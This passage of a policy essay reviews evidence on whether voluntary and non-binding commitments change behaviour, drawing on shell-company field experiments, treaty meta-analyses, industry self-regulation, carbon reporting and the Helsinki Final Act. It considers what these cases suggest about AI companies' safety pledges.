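The remaining firms refused the business or accepted an uncertified copy. Firms in tax havens were nearly three times as likely to comply fully as firms in OECD countries, whose governments had led the writing of the standards. Allred and colleagues suggest that small tax havens responded to outside scrutiny because they had so much to lose. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because researchers cannot randomly assign countries to be tax havens.

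They did randomise the wording of the emails. In the basic version, the consultant did not mention any rules. In others, he mentioned the FATF's standards, either alone or with a warning about legal penalties or an appeal to do the right thing as reputable businessmen. If firms were breaking the standards out of ignorance, or if threats or appeals to conscience worked, more of them should have asked for certified identification in reply to these versions.

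| What the customer mentioned | All countries | Tax havens | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 19% | 40% | 14% |
| The standards | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| The standards and penalties | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| The standards and proper conduct | 16% | 36% | 11% |

The table gives the share of emails that led to full compliance. Across all countries, no message raised that share, and the small falls could be due to chance, as could the small differences in the OECD countries.

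Full compliance changed clearly only in tax havens, where it fell by 16 points when the customer mentioned penalties. This drop is less alarming than it looks, since more firms did not reply, probably because careful firms avoided a suspicious customer. When the customer appealed to proper conduct, the share of tax-haven firms that refused outright rose from 6 to 14 percent. Firms in developing countries reacted mainly by ignoring the email. The share that did not reply rose from 51 to 65 percent when the customer mentioned only the standards.

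The messages showed both that the customer knew the rules and that he would rather not follow them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Firms might respond differently to a neutral reminder from a regulator.

In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) found that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. Mentioning the American tax authority made firms less willing to offer an anonymous company, but also less likely to comply fully.

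Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's grades for countries were a poor guide to whether firms in those countries followed three of its recommendations. A country's grade explained less than 4 percent of the variation in firms' compliance with the recommendation on tracing owners, and almost none for the other two. Counting strategies, laws and guidance documents may be a similarly poor way to judge progress on AI.

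In 2020–21 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,400 emails and a larger pool of firms. Countries had tightened their rules on company ownership over the previous decade, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports initial results that suggest firms had become no more careful, and perhaps less so. The standards may still have had some effect. The researchers randomised the emails, not the standards, so they could not observe how many firms would have asked for identification if the FATF had never existed.

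### What could carry over to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI company or a promise about AI. Some of the findings depend on conditions that also hold for frontier developers, but others probably do not apply to them.

Barrett and Dannenberg note that their groups of five were far smaller than the number of countries needed to limit climate change. Five is much closer to the number of leading AI companies, so how the players reacted to one another is especially relevant. In the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one player gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such players each, and their presence led the more cooperative players to cut back in the second round. Some AI companies have put a similar reaction in writing, as OpenAI did in its framework's clause about less careful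 competitors.

The size of the review's effect is less likely to carry over. A student could take home at most €38.50, whereas an AI company might gain billions by releasing a model first. The students could also see what everyone had contributed, but outsiders cannot see most of a company's safety work. And a student who held back chips only kept them, while a company that skips its tests can take customers from a more careful rival. These differences suggest that a review would have less effect in an AI race than in the laboratory. On the other hand, the students were identified to one another only by letters and played for real just once. A company has a reputation to protect and will need staff, customers and investors for years, so a bad grade could harm it more.

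The survey results apply most directly to elected governments. Voters could punish a government that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 and then failed to open a channel for whistleblowers, if they heard about it. Company executives do not face voters, and nobody in these surveys answered as an employee, customer or investor. The finding about half-kept promises may still apply to companies, because several AI companies have published safety frameworks that leave out part of what they promised in Seoul. But Americans in the survey could compare a 5 percent cut with a 25 percent pledge, and AI companies have rarely promised anything so easy to measure.

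Governments could back up criticism with trade measures, such as the limits on market access that President Macron proposed. Research on climate policy suggests that such measures would divide countries. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were most likely to see trade measures linked to climate performance as legitimate and useful. Other countries were more worried that the measures would damage international cooperation.

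Following the rules could lose AI developers business, as it could the firms that sold shell companies, so developers are likely to react similarly to an offer of extra money. They are unlikely to be as ignorant of the rules. In a follow-up survey, about 70 percent of the firms did not know about the international standards, whereas AI companies have signed their own commitments and employ people to interpret them. Telling a frontier developer what it promised would therefore probably achieve little, though a reminder that others are checking might do more.

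There are too few AI companies for a good randomised experiment, but researchers could randomise the requests they send to companies instead. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House to reward outsiders who reported flaws in their systems. A research team could report several hundred real flaws and quote this promise in a randomly chosen half of the reports. If companies fixed the flaws in those reports sooner than the others, or paid for them more often, that would be evidence that an unenforceable promise can change a developer's conduct when someone cites it.

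## Statistical studies of treaties and voluntary programmes

Experimenters can randomly assign who makes a promise, but usually only when little is at stake. Statistical studies cover real treaties and companies, with decades of records on matters such as trade and pollution. However, governments and companies chose what to join, so selection is again a problem.

### Whether treaties do better

Critics of soft law often compare it with treaties and assume that treaties work. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the largest test of that assumption, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* reports that only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to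 combine their results. They covered 53 of the more than 250,000 existing treaties.

To combine results on subjects as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each one to a common scale:

z = estimated effect ÷ uncertainty of the estimate (its standard error)

A high z can come from a large effect or from a very precise estimate of a small one. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties had an effect than at showing how large it was.

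Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The main world trade agreement was associated with a fall in child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with a rise.

Selection may have made human rights treaties look worse than they are, although it usually makes agreements look better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign these treaties to gain diplomatic credit, expecting few consequences if they break them. If conditions in those countries were already getting worse, a treaty that had no effect would still look harmful.

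The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement and policy field among the planned comparisons, so the researchers did not find this pattern just by searching the data. But governments do not add sanctions to treaties at random. They may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case that intention, rather than the sanctions, would explain the better results.

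Studies found larger effects when they measured change from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal process that follows. If they are right, soft law could have much of the same influence, because governments negotiate and sign declarations too. Another explanation is that governments sign treaties when they have already begun to change.

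Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD also did better than those negotiated through UN agencies, and effects seemed to shrink as more countries took part. Economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so their better results may come from the subject rather than the number of countries taking part. The findings therefore may not mean that the OECD Principles will work better than a declaration with 86 signatories.

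### Why binding and non-binding agreements are hard to compare

Governments increasingly choose not to make treaties. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements made by American agencies, along with over 800 joint statements. They filed 23 information requests and sued three departments because nobody in the government kept a full list. Over the same period, the average number of binding agreements that presidents made each year without a Senate vote on a treaty fell from 257 under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama.

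By 2016 the non-binding agreements in the collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones, even though many non-binding agreements were missing from it. The Defense Department alone had identified about 6,000 documents that might qualify and had released only several hundred. Officials and scholars in nearly all the other countries surveyed reported a similar rise. In Mexico, 70 percent of the agreements that the foreign ministry reviewed were non-binding.

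These counts show that non-binding agreements are popular, but they don't show whether governments keep them. Simply comparing compliance with binding and non-binding agreements would mislead, and interviews by Bradley and colleagues help explain why. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the agency preferred non-binding agreements because its funding might be cut. A State Department lawyer said the United States preferred binding ones when it wanted the other country to pay attention. If governments choose soft law when they are less sure that the parties will do what they promise, compliance with it will be lower even if legal force makes no difference.

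The bias can also make non-binding agreements look more effective than they are. More than half of the formal non-binding agreements provided for regulators to cooperate or exchange information. Neither side gains much by cheating on such a deal, so high compliance would be weak evidence that the promise itself changed behaviour.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that agreements also differ in how much they demand and whether anyone reviews performance. A fair comparison would need binding and non-binding agreements that were alike in both respects, and such pairs are rare.

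Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, used case studies rather than statistical comparisons. They judged an agreement by how far it changed behaviour in ways that helped solve an environmental problem, which is closer to measuring effect than compliance. Their cases included the ozone agreements and a non-binding scheme for trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Case studies can trace how officials turned a promise into action, but a handful of them cannot establish the average difference between binding and non-binding agreements. The chemicals scheme is especially hard to classify because governments replaced it with a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. Anyone measuring the scheme's effect has to decide how much of the later conduct to credit to it.

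The World Health Organization's non-binding code on the international recruitment of health workers seems to have achieved little. Such recruitment can leave poor countries short of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, held eleven months and four years after the code was adopted. Both times, most informants said the code had not significantly changed policy. The interviews don't show what would have happened without the code, but officials had little reason to understate its influence.

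### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Company programmes are easier to test because many companies join and many do not. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required every member to take part. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

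*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on emissions that American factories had to report to the EPA. It covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. Comparing how much members and non-members polluted would therefore have biased the results against the programme. King and Lenox instead studied how fast companies reduced their emissions and whether that rate changed once the programme began.

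After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 1.7 points among members, after adjusting for differences such as company size:

estimated effect = 1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year

On another measure, which compared companies with others in their branch of industry, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared companies with their own records before and after joining or leaving, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this check used little data. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm.

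The comparison may also understate the programme's benefits. Responsible Care might have encouraged campaigners to put more pressure on companies outside it, and so caused some of the non-members' improvement. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the programme also covered.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported great progress since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows why such reports would have been poor evidence that the programme worked.

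### The UN Global Compact

Since 2000 the UN Global Compact has asked companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, later, corruption. To join, a company needs a letter of support from its chief executive. Members must publish a progress report each year, but the UN does not verify it. Until 2009, a company could go four years without reporting before the UN removed it from the list of members.

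The Compact's designers chose this approach because they expected companies to learn from one another's examples. They made joining easy so that companies with serious problems would take part. The Hiroshima reporting framework has a similar design, though its questions are more specific.

*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that were most costly to change, and better only on more superficial ones. This mixed result suggests that the difference was not only due to worse companies joining. Members seem to have made cheap improvements while avoiding expensive ones, and the UN's name may have helped them look responsible.

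The researchers used three methods to deal with selection. They compared changes among members with changes among non-members, matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its conduct. Matching accounts only for observable differences, and an instrumental variable gives misleading results if it affects conduct in some other way. Because the methods can fail for different reasons, using all three is safer than relying on one.

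The results apply to American companies, which already faced fairly strong laws and public scrutiny. Membership might do more in countries where companies know less about good practice. But the United States had an active local network, which gave members there a good opportunity to learn from one another.

### Programmes with outside checks

Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002 the industry said it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association introduced outside monitoring of Responsible Care in 2005. Berliner and Prakash report that a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found a significant change afterwards, with members beginning to pollute less than non-members.

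This is good evidence for outside checks because it concerns the same industry and the same association. The test is imperfect because the association had also changed the rules that companies had to follow. King's research may have contributed to the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

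But audits do not always help. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify organisations that meet it. Berliner and Prakash cite research that found certified American plants complied better with air-pollution law, but also a British study that found no improvement in regulatory performance. One possible reason is that auditors check a company's management system, not whether its pollution falls below a particular level.

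The EPA's 33/50 programme had no outside auditors or penalties, but it set precise targets. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Participants reduced their emissions more than other companies did, according to a study by Khanna and Damon that Berliner and Prakash cite. Anyone could check a company's progress in the EPA's public records, and companies may also have wanted to please the agency because it regulated them.

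American nuclear operators worked under even stronger pressure. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the operators' own safety institute, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its assessment of an operator with the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Like frontier AI developers, the operators were few, but regulation limited competition between them, while AI developers compete hard.

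### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

The British rule on emissions reporting took effect in 2013. It required listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions and a ratio of emissions to a measure such as sales, but not to cut emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared factories and power plants owned by these companies with those owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, using data from ten years around the start of the rule.

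Relative to the others, the British companies cut total emissions by about 8 percent and emissions per unit of sales by about 10 percent. Their gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts do not seem to have hurt them much financially.

The government decided which companies had to report, so selection is a smaller problem here than in studies of voluntary programmes. Because the emissions data came from verified records for the EU's carbon market, a company could not improve its result just by describing itself more favourably. But the rule applied to all the British companies at once, so other changes in Britain around 2013 could have affected the result. The same regulations introduced wider environmental reporting, which Downar and colleagues accept may have contributed.

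More than two-thirds of the British companies in the study had already taken part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme with no binding reporting standards. Emissions from individual sites were public too, but investors had to add them up to get a company's total. The compulsory reporting rule still had an effect, perhaps because it put that total where investors would see it. Downar and colleagues also cite a study by Grewal of companies that were already disclosing voluntarily, in which the British companies reported larger cuts than companies the rule did not cover. Compulsory reporting therefore seems to have led to cuts that voluntary reporting had not.

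The size of the effect is less certain. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same rule and found a cut of about 16 percent. It used companies' voluntary disclosures and outside estimates, whereas Downar and colleagues used verified data for individual sites. This difference may explain much of the gap, and is a good reason to be careful with effects measured from companies' own accounts.

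### Monitoring, sanctions and precision

The company studies differ in method, but the programmes with the weakest results had much in common.

| Programme | What companies had to meet | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Targets they set themselves | The companies, though emissions data were public | Members improved no faster than others, and perhaps more slowly |
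| Responsible Care with outside monitoring | A revised management system | Outside auditors | Members polluted less than others |
| UN Global Compact | Broad principles | Nobody checked the reports | Members did worse on costly matters and better on superficial ones |
| 33/50 | Numerical cuts by set dates | Anyone, using public records | Participants cut emissions more than others |
| British carbon reporting | A legal duty to publish a total | Investors, with verified data for many sites | Emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to others |

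Public data alone did not make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox had to match factories to companies, weight hundreds of chemicals and adjust for size before they could tell which companies were improving. Few customers or investors would have done that. The British rule and the 33/50 targets gave outsiders simpler figures. Monitoring may work only if outsiders can easily understand the results.

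This may also explain why transparency seemed to help companies improve but did not make treaties more effective. Governments often report on themselves, and other governments may have little reason to respond to a poor report. A company that publishes poor figures could lose investors or customers, which is a kind of sanction.

The evidence on precision is weaker. The more successful programmes have numerical targets and standard measures, but these also make monitoring easier, so the studies cannot separate the effect of precision from that of monitoring. Researchers are also more likely to study promises they can measure. King and Lenox note that their research would have been almost impossible in many industries.

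AI has no equivalent of the EPA's emissions records, so ratings of AI companies depend mostly on what the companies publish. If regulators in the EU and California published the incident reports they now receive, and did so by company and in a standard form, researchers could begin to compare developers that sign new commitments with those that do not.

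## The Helsinki Final Act as a historical case

An average over many agreements can hide one that mattered a great deal. Defenders of soft law often point to the Helsinki Final Act, which 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed on 1 August 1975. It had no legal force, and the communist governments that signed it apparently did not intend to keep its human rights promises. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed fourteen years later, and historians disagree about how much the Final Act contributed.

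### What each side thought it had gained

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954. No peace treaty had settled Europe's borders after the Second World War, as a chronology from the Centre for Contemporary British History explains, and Moscow wanted other governments to accept the existing borders and the division of Germany. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) reports that Moscow also hoped its allies would get goods and technology from the West that the stagnant Soviet economy could not supply. West European governments wanted people and information to cross the Iron Curtain more freely. The American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, cared more about arms control. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) reports him saying that the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions "in Swahili" for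 all the difference they would make.

The negotiators sorted their proposals into three groups, which they called baskets:

- Security: ten principles for relations between states, and advance notice of large military exercises.
- Economics: trade, industry, science and the environment.
- Humanitarian matters: divided families, marriages between citizens of different states, travel, journalists' working conditions, and cultural exchange.

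Two of the ten principles were hard to reconcile. Governments promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs (Principle VI), but they also promised to respect human rights and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights" (Principle VII). LeBlanc (2002), reviewing a book on the subject, recalls that most observers expected non-intervention to take precedence if the two conflicted. However, the governments had agreed to apply all ten principles equally, so no government could claim that one principle outranked another.

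The United States and other Western governments insisted that the Final Act was not a treaty. One likely reason is that a treaty would have looked more like legal recognition of Soviet gains, including the annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the United States had never accepted. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977) notes that the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to stating this outright in the text. The negotiators settled for a technical clause at the end of *The Helsinki Final Act* (Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 1975), which describes the text as "not eligible for registration" with the UN, where states register their treaties.

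According to Schachter, a government that breaks a non-binding promise owes no compensation and cannot be taken to court for it. But the other parties can still expect the government to instruct its officials to comply, and they gain the right to complain about matters that were previously its internal affairs.

Few people in 1975 expected much from that right. Baudet reports that the New York Times called the Final Act a sell-out, because the West had accepted the partition of Europe and gotten nothing legally binding in return. A commentator in Le Monde called it a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read".

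### How people in the East used the text

The governments had promised to publish the Final Act and make it known as widely as possible. Newspapers in the East printed it, and Fry writes that millions of people learned what their rulers had accepted. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document breaches. Activists set up similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. By early 1977 Orlov's group had published 19 reports on subjects such as religious freedom, divided families and national minorities.

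In Czechoslovakia, about 300 people launched Charter 77 in January 1977 to report on whether the government obeyed its own laws and kept its international promises. In Poland, a committee that defended workers organised a Helsinki group in 1979 and helped form the trade union Solidarity a year later.

These groups could do little without allies abroad. Members of the US Congress met dissidents in Moscow less than a month after the signing, and in June 1976 Congress created a Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe to monitor compliance. President Gerald Ford's administration opposed the commission, and Ford signed the law in private. That November the commission sent a mission to 18 of the signatory countries, which it described in its *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976). Its two-year review, *Implementation of the Final Act*, called the communist governments' gestures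 of compliance "dilatory and largely cosmetic". It also criticised the way France, Britain and the United States issued visas.

Communist governments responded to the monitors with arrests. In early 1977 the Soviet authorities charged Orlov with treason and detained four other prominent activists. The Czechoslovak government arrested the playwright Václav Havel and other Charter 77 spokesmen, and many who signed the charter lost their jobs.

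### The review meetings

The signatories had agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how each was carrying out the Final Act. At a preparatory meeting that summer, they adopted a rule that delegates could not close the main meeting until they had set the time and place of the next one.

Some communist governments made concessions just before the Belgrade review. About 1,150 Jews a month left the Soviet Union in 1976, and Fry reports that the figure rose to about 1,800 shortly before the review. Czechoslovakia resolved 13 of 20 outstanding cases of families divided between it and the United States. Fry thinks these governments wanted to improve their records before others examined them. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game may have responded similarly to the prospect of a grade. By the mid-1980s, however, few Jews could leave the Soviet Union.

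The Belgrade meeting lasted from October 1977 to March 1978 and went badly. The delegates considered more than 90 proposals and adopted none, and the head of the Swiss delegation called the meeting 1 percent success and 99 percent failure. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, named people whom communist governments had persecuted, which many Western diplomats found embarrassing. The Soviet delegate called this interference in internal affairs, but he also attacked the United States over its own internal affairs, including unemployment and discrimination against Black Americans. Fry argues that these attacks helped to establish that one state could call another to account for its treatment of its own citizens.

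The signatories agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980. By then Western delegates commonly named individual prisoners. Meanwhile, the Soviet authorities had arrested more than 150 people in six months for their human-rights beliefs and sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. Pap summarises Douglas Selvage's research in the files of communist security services, which shows that these services had crushed organised dissent in most of the Soviet bloc by 1980–82. A researcher scoring compliance at that point would have recorded a clear failure.

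The reviews also had some influence in the United States. President Jimmy Carter's administration reviewed the cases of alleged political prisoners. It also asked the Senate to approve two UN human-rights treaties that communist delegates at Belgrade had criticised the United States for not joining. Campaigners for racial equality and for easier immigration quoted the Final Act to the US government.

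### Whether the Final Act helped to end communist rule

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) makes the best-known case for a large effect. He argues that human-rights norms from the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism by changing the agenda of East–West relations and giving opponents of the regimes a common platform. According to his earlier chapter, *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), the Final Act made human rights a legitimate subject in relations between governments, which encouraged independent groups to form and justified their links with sympathisers in the West. These groups then challenged regimes that had long monopolised public life. Thomas does not claim that this was the only cause and accepts that the effect was stronger in some countries than in others.

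Historian Sarah Snyder traced the network that connected dissidents with Western activists, legislators and diplomats. This network helps explain how the cause survived the arrests. The KGB could imprison Orlov, but it could not stop people in Washington from asking about him. Selvage found that communist governments needed Western economic help and arms-control agreements, so they could not simply ignore these people.

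The main objection is that the promises were the same in 1976, 1980 and 1984, yet the Soviet Union did not begin to take them seriously until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, Bond (2025) thinks the Final Act played a key role in ending the Cold War, but even he describes the reviews of its first decade as unproductive. Other explanations include the long stagnation of the Soviet economy and the burden of competing with American military power. In a foreword to Fry's book, Paul Cerjan, an American general, expected historians to argue for years about President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan and the Chernobyl disaster.

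Gorbachev's reasons are also disputed. Oliver Bange, another historian whose work Pap reviews, argues that the Soviet leadership traded concessions on human rights for progress on military security. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, saw this as a sell-out. If Bange is right, the norms didn't persuade the Soviet leadership, but they may still have determined which concessions it had to make, because Western governments had spent ten years asking for them.

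Albania, the only communist state in Europe that refused to sign, provides a rough comparison. It too gave up one-party rule, in 1990, so a communist government could fall without having joined the Helsinki process. This is weak evidence against Thomas, because by then Albanians had watched the neighbouring regimes collapse. Albanian archives also provide some evidence for his argument, showing that the country's leaders stayed out partly because they thought their hold on power depended on isolation. At least one communist government therefore considered the Final Act dangerous before it had any effect.

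The Final Act probably influenced how the regimes fell, because when Gorbachev loosened control, people in several countries already had a public record, foreign contacts and a list of demands. The Czechoslovak authorities had arrested Havel in 1977, and he became the country's president at the end of 1989. But the Act probably did not bring down any government by itself.

### What legal force had added

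The Soviet Union had already accepted a binding version of many of the Final Act's promises when it ratified the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973. Zhovtis, a human-rights defender from Kazakhstan who grew up in the Soviet Union, writes in *The Impact of the Helsinki Accords on Civil Society Development* that everyone was sure the socialist states would ignore their obligations under the Covenant. People had no illusions about the Final Act either, he says, yet it was the Final Act that prompted activists to organise.

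Legal force cannot explain the difference, because the non-binding Final Act drew a larger response than the binding covenant. Heads of government had signed the Final Act in front of the world's press, and their countries' newspapers had printed it. It also provided for meetings at which other governments would ask questions. The United States had signed the Final Act but did not ratify the covenant until 1992, so until then an American diplomat who accused Moscow of breaking the covenant would have been citing a treaty that his own country had not joined.

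The comparison is imperfect, however, because the covenant took effect only in March 1976, less than two months before Orlov founded his group, so activists had had little time to use it. Charter 77 relied on both documents. Its founding declaration begins with the UN covenants, which had just become part of Czechoslovak law, and cites Helsinki as the place where the government had confirmed them. Principle VII of the Final Act also refers to the covenants. Some of the Final Act's authority therefore came from binding law, but the Act also gave foreign governments an occasion to complain, which the covenant had not done.

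### From voluntary notice to inspections

The military promises in the Final Act were modest. Governments agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance, and described this commitment as resting "upon a voluntary basis". The Belgrade review found that every state had done so, including those that imprisoned people for monitoring Principle VII. Both promises had the same legal status, so legal status can't explain the difference in compliance. The simplest explanation is that announcing an exercise was a small burden on the Soviet leadership, while tolerating monitors such as Orlov threatened its hold on power.

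Advance notice of military exercises did little on its own to make anyone safer. In 1981 the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops for an exercise that Fry describes as an attempt to intimidate Poland. Western governments wanted earlier notice and a way to verify it. The signatories began negotiating in Stockholm in January 1984, spent most of the first year arguing about procedure, and finished in September 1986, after stopping the clock to avoid missing their deadline. They called the new measures "politically binding".

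| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | The host decides whom to invite | The host must invite every signatory if 17,000 troops take part |
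| Very large exercises | No limit | None above 75,000 troops without more than a year's notice |
| Inspection | None | On demand |

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to name an area and ask to inspect it. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the inspection but could not use the dispute to delay it. The inspectors had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air, and then sent a report to every signatory. A state could refuse further inspections after accepting three in a year, and it could keep inspectors out of sensitive military sites.

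According to Fry, the Soviet Union had never before agreed in an East–West accord to on-site checks of military activity on its territory. The measures needed no ratification and took effect on 1 January 1987, just over three months after the talks ended.

The signatories seem to have followed these rules. In 1987 the Warsaw Pact held eight exercises large enough to require observers, and NATO held nine. A minister told Parliament that Britain had sent observers to all the relevant ones (Hansard, 1988). Another minister said that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the rules (Hansard, 1989), and the government later described inspections as routine (Hansard, 1990). British ministers had some reason to defend an agreement Britain had signed, but they were reporting on an adversary and would have gained nothing by hiding a serious breach. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, counted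 18 inspections. The reports suggest that states followed the rules each time, although he heard occasional rumours that some had ignored the spirit of the rules.

Selection explains part of this success, since the Soviet Union accepted inspections in August 1986, when Gorbachev already wanted better relations with the West. Both sides also wanted to avoid mistaking an exercise for an attack, so the agreement was partly a matter of coordination. More ambitious talks on cutting the two alliances' forces in Europe began in 1973 and fizzled out in 1987 (Lachowski and Rotfeld 2002, *Success or Failure*). Their failure does not prove that soft law works better than a treaty, because governments would have had to give up troops and not just secrecy.

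Lundin suggests that measures of this kind also helped make later agreements on conventional and nuclear disarmament easier to reach. The signatories extended the measures in 1990, and in March 1994 Russian inspectors watched a British commando brigade exercise in Scotland, according to Hansard (1997).

### The Final Act at fifty

At a meeting in Moscow in October 1991, the signatories declared that their human-rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern" to all of them. The Soviet Union had argued the opposite at Belgrade. The conference later became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 members.

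Assessments written for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were mostly gloomy. Bond credits the Final Act with successfully regulating relations between hostile blocs for its first 25 years, but says that Vladimir Putin has since violated all ten principles. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In recent years it has also refused to allow inspections of its military activity or to deal with experts investigating human-rights violations in occupied parts of Ukraine. The OSCE cannot force it to comply.

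A treaty would not obviously have done better. The UN Charter is binding and also forbids invasions, and Zhovtis complains that autocracies routinely ignore binding human-rights treaties without consequences. Russia's conduct shows how much the Helsinki arrangements depended on Moscow wanting something from the West, such as trade or good relations. A government that no longer values these has little reason to answer questions at a review meeting.

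Western governments also weakened the process. Bond cites the 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, which he thinks was morally justifiable but hardly respected the Helsinki principles, and Britain and Ireland's refusal to let the OSCE play any part in Northern Ireland. Russia could then complain of double standards with some justification.

The OSCE makes nearly all decisions by consensus. This lets one member block action, and for several years the organization has been unable to hold its regular human-rights meetings. But the rule also prevents members from weakening the promises they made in 1990 and 1991. Most AI companies, by contrast, can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like.

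### Which of these conditions exist for AI

The Helsinki promises had the most influence when people inside a country could quote them, other governments reviewed them regularly, and the government breaking them needed something from its critics. Even then, results took more than a decade.

Campaigners can already quote some AI commitments. British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments against Google, and the Midas Project has used OpenAI's own promises against it. The Bletchley Declaration offers much less to quote. Broken AI commitments are also harder to notice than the abuses Orlov's group recorded. A Soviet family knew immediately when it could not get an exit visa, but a customer cannot tell when a company has skipped a safety test. The company's employees are best placed to notice, and they could lose their jobs for reporting it, though they don't risk a labour camp. If governments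 open the secure whistleblower channels they promised in Paris in November 2026, those channels could therefore matter more than the rest of that declaration.

AI governance mostly lacks regular reviews. The OECD collects reports from governments and companies, but none of them has to attend a meeting where others review its failures case by case. The AI summits have tended to adopt a new text without examining the results of the last one. The delegates at Belgrade had to agree on a date for another meeting before they could leave, but the signatories in Paris did not set one.

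The link to trade and security is even weaker in AI governance. The Soviet Union wanted recognised borders, technology and arms control from the same governments that asked about its prisoners. President Macron's proposal on market access would create a similar link for companies, but no government has adopted it. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, probably need less from the countries that signed the declarations of autumn 2026 than the Soviet Union needed from the West.

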